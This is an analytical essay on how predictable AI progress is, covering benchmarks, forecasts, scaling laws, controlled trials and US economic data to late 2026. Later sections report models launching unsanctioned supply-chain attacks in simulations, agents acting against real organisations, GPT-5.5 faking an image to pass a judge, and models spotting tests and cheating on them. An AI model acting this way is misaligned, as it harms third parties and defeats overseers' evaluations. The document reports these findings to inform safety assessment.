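A technology can change quickly without producing large forecast errors. Computer chips improved enormously for decades, but at such a steady rate that firms could plan factories around it. Predictability also depends on what people are forecasting. Someone might foresee what AI will be able to do but get the date wrong by years, or get both right and misjudge the effect on jobs and prices.

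### How fast AI has improved

Scores on some of the hardest tests have risen very quickly.

| Test | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 13% in late 2025 (GPT-5 Pro); 38% in early 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 98% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | Under 1% in March 2026 (every leading model) | 62.7% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
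| METR's 50% time horizon (mostly software tasks) | About 1 hour in February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | At least 16 hours in spring 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and the Tier 4 ones can take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the 38%. The 98% is OpenAI's own figure, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

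Part of the last jump may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A flawless mathematician who lost a mark on each of those 19 problems would have scored only 62% on the old version. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others.

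People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but no leading model reached 1% when the test came out, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard "harness", the software through which a model takes the test, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

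To measure an AI's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the AI the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long it can work alone. An AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

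An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of one-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

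This measure is now close to its ceiling. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has few failures to fit a curve to, so it warns that any result above 16 hours is unreliable. The true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview might be 17 hours or 60. The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this rose to about three and a half hours with the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

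Researchers usually respond to a beaten test by writing a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and up to $300 to spend on each problem. Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, solved two (3%). Yet in November Claude helped to produce the apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A rise from near zero to near 100% shows that AI has passed through the range of difficulty a test covers, but not how much harder problems can get.

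### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts argued about extinction also included shorter-term questions. By late 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

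| What AI did | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its eventual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Reached its eventual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reached its eventual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

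Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

But over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so these results don't show which group's estimate of extinction risk is better.

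A more recent survey had a similar result. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of a set of very hard programming problems AI would solve. The median answers were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This five-year error amounts to only a few problems, because the set had just 15, according to a reader's comment. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three.

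Other forecasters did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by a group called AI Digest. Most found it through X or a newsletter, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

| Question | Starting point | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
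| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

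The forecasts of test scores were impressively close for a field seen as unpredictable, but some of that accuracy was luck. The FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the measured score, but Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems, so the measured score may have been too low. The forecasters also had to predict only one year ahead, compared with two or three years for participants in the 2022 tournament.

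Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. People can evidently agree about next year's scores while disagreeing by decades about how soon those scores imply human-level AI will arrive. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the arrival date.

Forecasting errors have gone in both directions. In 2019 Coefficient Giving commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

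AI progress can also surprise the people who design the tests. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved its games to need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

### Forecasts of when it would happen

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. When they started writing, its dates were close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

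In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, a year in the story takes about a year and a half in reality. The error grows with the length of the forecast, so a ten-year forecast would be more than five years too early.

The 65% combines results that vary a lot. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. A later comment in the newsletter Second Thoughts put revenue even further ahead of the prediction.

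Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 66% of the pace predicted in the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in their corrected one. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method, and one method gives 84%. The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but it would be better if someone else had graded the predictions.

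If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both had moved their dates later during 2025, while AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold that year.

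Bolder predictions failed more obviously. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the November 2026 proof holds up, he named the wrong company but was early by less than a year.

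A famous 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra erred in the other direction. It estimated when transformative AI would become affordable by projecting how much computing such AI would need and how much people would buy. A retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the online forum LessWrong, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain lets a given amount of computing do 3.7 times as much work, while a 200% gain lets it do 243 times as much.

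Cotra had taken the 30% mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image recognition, but had plenty left to find for the newest systems. She had said this was the part of her model she was least sure of. She also came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, so the mistake is little evidence that she was a poor forecaster. A date that depends on several growth rates can be badly wrong if just one of them is wrong.

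### Forecasts of what would follow

The people in the AI Digest survey probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have led them to predict at most about $19 billion.

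However, the forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected worries about jobs and safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year. The share of Americans who called computers or technology the country's most important problem ended up at less than a third of the median forecast.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many had reasoned, apparently correctly, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But the rating could also rise if a model gave substantial help to someone with only basic training, and they underestimated how soon that would happen.

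Epoch suggests that forecasters did worse on these questions partly because they had less data to extrapolate. Effects on society also depend on customers, voters and regulators. The effects that matter most for abundance, such as economic growth, are even further removed from AI itself. Revenue of $30 billion is about 0.1% of American GDP, so an economist's estimate of it could be off by half and their forecast of economic growth could still be right.

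### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Some aspects of AI are remarkably regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described "scaling laws", which relate a language model's errors to its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text used for training. E is the error no model can remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. A and B are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so doubling the size of the model shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the text shrinks the third by about 18%. OpenAI used this kind of regularity to predict GPT-4's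 final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A developer can know how well a model will predict text before knowing whether it can write a sonnet or find a flaw in a web browser. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many "emergent abilities", which they identified from tasks where small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities do appear this way, developers might get no warning of dangerous ones.

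The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its expected score for complete answers is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
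|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on individual digits could rise steadily from one model to the next while accuracy on whole answers stayed near zero and then shot up. A researcher would see the improvement coming by measuring digits but not by measuring whole answers.

This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them harmless. A bank needs the whole number to be right, and a break-in to a computer network either succeeds or fails. Researchers can also find a smooth measure more easily after an ability has appeared, because by then they know what to look for. Developers have repeatedly been surprised by what their systems do in use.

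An average over many tests rises more smoothly than the score on any one of them, because some scores jump while others barely move. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

Progress looks less predictable over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Extending the earlier trend for two years would have given a forecast 14 points too low, about as much as AI gains when algorithms become nine times as efficient. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival could not have been predicted from the earlier trend, even though that trend was regular.

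Growth in time horizons sped up too. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. At that rate, going from one hour to 16 would have taken 28 months, but it took about 13. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. That prediction will be hard to check unless METR gets longer tasks.

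### Whether other technologies are easier to predict

A good way to separate speed from unpredictability comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the history of 53 technologies. Costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, as they have for computer chips. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with a steady drift. In its simplest form,

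next year's y = this year's y + μ + a random shock.

The average yearly change is μ, and K is the typical size of the shock. A dynamic technology has a large μ and an unpredictable one has a large K. To test the model, Farmer and Lafond went back to earlier years, made forecasts using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened next. If the shocks are independent, a forecast τ years ahead that uses m years of data has a typical error of

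K√(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root accounts for shocks adding up over time. The second accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the slope from only m years of data, since a small error in the slope adds a larger error to the forecast each year. If K is 10% and the forecaster has five years of data, the typical error, measured in logarithms, is about 11% after one year, 32% after five and 55% after ten. The ten-year error is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets shocks carry over from one year to the next.

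Using a different rule doesn't remove these errors. Wright's law predicts costs from the total amount produced, while Moore's law predicts them from time alone. A study quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's usually is too, and in the same direction.

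None of these studies ranks AI's forecast errors against those of other technologies, so calling AI "among the most unpredictable" is a judgement. The method doesn't fit AI well because AI has no single cost to follow, test scores can't go above 100%, and researchers replace the tests every year or two.

One rough comparison suggests that AI is harder to predict than most subjects. On the 2019 Metaculus questions, forecasts about AI scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions. A score of zero is no better than a flat guess, and higher scores are better. However, some of the AI questions concerned events more than six years away, and distant events are naturally harder to predict.

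But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts made some of their largest errors about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the real figure of 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. It isn't obvious that AI was harder to predict than green technology, though AI did better than these forecasters expected and green technology did worse.

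The case that AI is dynamic is much stronger than the case that it is uniquely unpredictable. Year-ahead forecasts of overall capability have been decent, though forecasts of dates and social effects have often been poor.

Longer forecasts remain very wide. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy might slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research might accelerate it. Farmer and Lafond's formula helps explain why the range can be this wide even when forecasts for next year are good. With only two years of data since the trend changed, the typical error of a forecast four years ahead is nearly three times that of a forecast one year ahead, assuming the trend doesn't change again.

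## Controlled tests of what AI can do, for good and ill

Controlled tests can show whether a person gets more done with AI than without it, and whether a customer would pay for what the AI produces. Benchmark scores don't show either. In one kind of controlled test, researchers decide at random who may use AI and compare the two groups, so any difference probably comes from the AI and not from the sort of people who like using it. In the other kind, they give AI a piece of work that a person has already done and judge both results by the same standard.

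Most controlled tests of AI are small and short. A trial might follow a few dozen people for some weeks, while a firm can spend years reorganizing its work around a new tool, and an attacker who fails one month can try again the next. These tests are therefore good evidence about what a particular AI did for the people in the trial, but much weaker evidence about effects on a whole economy.

### Programmers with and without AI

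Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects where they had worked for about five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude models through Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

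The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, adding about 23 minutes to a two-hour job. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The programmers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they must often have used it while it was slowing them down. This is a reason to be wary of workers' reports of how much time AI saves them, including the engineers' reports that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

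But these programmers knew their code very well and their projects had strict standards, so AI was probably less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs.

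| Group | Change in time when programmers could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference, and METR considers them unreliable because the trial was losing its comparison group. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder.

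Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Overall, AI would save her 27.5% of the time. But if she keeps those three jobs out of the trial because she is unwilling to do them without AI, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain the most. Trials like METR's will get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

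### Whole projects

Human-level AI would have to do nearly every task itself, which is much harder than helping a programmer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

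When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores as of July 2026.

| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (the previous leader) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder reported a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, from a count that covered only 218 of the projects.

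Some of the improvement may come from the test conditions. The newest systems had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that checked the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, counting failures, while the professionals charged $633 on average. Its actual spending was lower, but someone would also have had to pay to check which results were acceptable. One success in six attempts is also far less reliable than human-level AI would have to be.

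Projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so time horizons can't simply be applied to other work. AI still fails at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can write code in minutes that would take a person hours.

The Center for AI Safety also used an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. Claims about the quality of an AI's work deserve some suspicion if another AI graded it.

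Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that human-level AI had arrived, because the index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. But the score also gives no credit for work that a professional could fix in half an hour, and the index excludes some kinds of programming, which AI is relatively good at. AI could therefore be very useful to the freelancers themselves even if its score is low.

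### Original research

Unlike freelancers working from a client's brief, researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer. Recursive self-improvement may depend on whether AI can do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers about AI. For each question, an AI agent using Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of credit, plus computing for experiments, to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

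The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

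Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the leading researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, have argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But they released much of the material for others to judge, and the scores of 1 and 2 were not borderline.

The result doesn't rule out a narrower kind of self-improvement. Some progress in AI comes from improving something a computer can measure, such as training speed, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat experts at this. If AI is weak mainly at judging what to study, it could still make the rest of research much faster, with people supplying that judgement.

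### Raising money and changing minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers, hired from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and the AI held typed conversations with people who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

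This skill could help a charity, but it could also help a swindler or a dishonest political campaign. In related experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with British policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

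Coaching the debaters, partly by letting them practise against the AI, didn't close the gap. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from making so many factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

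Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

So one conversation with today's AI is unlikely to change many people's minds permanently. But an election campaign only needs opinions to last until polling day, and an AI can talk to the same person every week. It would have to hold their attention, though. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, but participants were paid, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long unpaid.

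### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of the practical skill needed to make a biological weapon. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

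Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

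There were other signs of a modest benefit. More of the people with AI reached all but one of the 22 stages of the work that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimate from the combined data for all five tasks that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A lack of practical skill was evidently a serious obstacle for novices in the summer of 2025, with or without AI. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse, but a determined group would choose more experienced people, work together and take longer than eight weeks. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones might give fewer of the wrong answers that held people back.

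### Attacks that nobody requested

Researchers can also test for harm that no user intended. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they get from someone else. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

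The Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, and no real computers were at risk. In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model's behavior may vary with the situation. The 29.2% applies only to situations that gave the model an opportunity to attack, and it is hard to know how often similar ones arise in ordinary use.

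They do sometimes arise outside simulations. In another AI Security Institute test in July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet.

### Why safety tests can mislead

The AI Security Institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither of the models involved in July was on sale in the form the Institute tested. Hong and colleagues also used models without their usual safety filters. Such tests probably overstate the danger from the products on sale, but they may be a fair guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

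A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn. But a model may also attack a computer network because it has worked out that the network is fake and nobody will be hurt. Test awareness could therefore make the 29.2% either too low or too high.

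In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI discusses the model's awareness of tests and accepts that seeing no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, 1,000 independent runs without a failure are still just compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of 0.3%. That rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Models also cheat in tests of ability, which makes them look more capable than they are. The AI Security Institute has people read the transcripts before it publishes its results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected. No tester could guarantee this, because testers can't report cheating they haven't detected.

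### What the averages leave out

The average effects in these trials fall short of both the highest hopes and the worst fears. AI has not made experienced programmers several times faster in a trial, and it has not given most novices the skills of a virologist. But results vary a lot around these averages, and that variation matters more for harms than for benefits. An employer with a thousand tasks cares mainly about the average saving, while someone trying to prevent a pandemic has to worry about the most capable attacker, and a trial of 153 novices provides little information about that person.

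The results also go out of date within months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months. The biology trial came out six months after its participants left the laboratory, and by the time a careful trial is published, AI companies have usually released better models than the ones it tested.

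## What has been observed in the economy and in AI incidents

Official statistics and company records cover far more people than any trial, and over much longer periods. But they have no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same American economy without AI. Anyone who attributes a change in growth or employment to AI has to rule out other possible causes, which in 2026 included a war with Iran, a crackdown on immigration and persistent inflation.

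### Growth, productivity and jobs

These were the latest American figures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, as an annual rate | 4.3% (July–September 2026) | 2.2% in the previous quarter |
| Growth in output per hour over a year | 2.1% (to July–September 2026) | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | 4.5% a year earlier |
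| Workers' share of business output | 53.0% (July–September 2026) | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

Growth of 4.3% is fast for America, and AI contributed a good deal to it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment first among the causes, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the strength of business investment to the AI buildout. However, this growth came from building AI rather than using it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody finds a good use for it later. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. Private demand grew by 5.8%, but that measure doesn't subtract imports, so it counts imported chips in full.

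Quarterly growth also varies widely. It rose from 0.2% at the end of 2025 to 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, a roughly twentyfold increase, but AI's usefulness didn't increase twentyfold in those nine months. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the latest upward revision to investment, mainly because of new figures for software prices, and that another estimate is due on 23 December.

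The spending could also stop. The Korea Times puts the total cost of the buildout at $2.4 trillion and expects a crash that hurts pensions and consumer confidence. The Richmond Fed reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described three possible futures, including a milder version of this in which few firms adopt AI, the investments don't pay off, and the economy suffers.

Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is useful. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle. But this faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out.

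Economists who have looked for AI's effect on productivity have found little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. They do find that demand from data centres has made memory chips and some other goods more expensive, by enough to raise headline inflation. The Greek business site Newmoney reports that Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show. The site lists other explanations for the productivity growth, including remote work, digital records and a shortage of workers that has pushed employers to find efficiencies.

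Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives AI slightly more credit. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). That would be about a thirtieth of the roughly 14% rise over that time. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no AI effect. He calculates that output per hour grew in 2024 and 2025 because workers had more equipment, not because total factor productivity rose. He thought 2026 looked even worse, but the government has since raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, and third-quarter growth was 3.6%, so his figure for 2026 needs recalculating.

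Employment shows no sign of mass replacement by AI. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. US unemployment has fallen since then, and The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits recently reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Unemployment fell partly because retirements and the immigration crackdown shrank the workforce, so the rate could drop even though employers cut 6,000 jobs in November.

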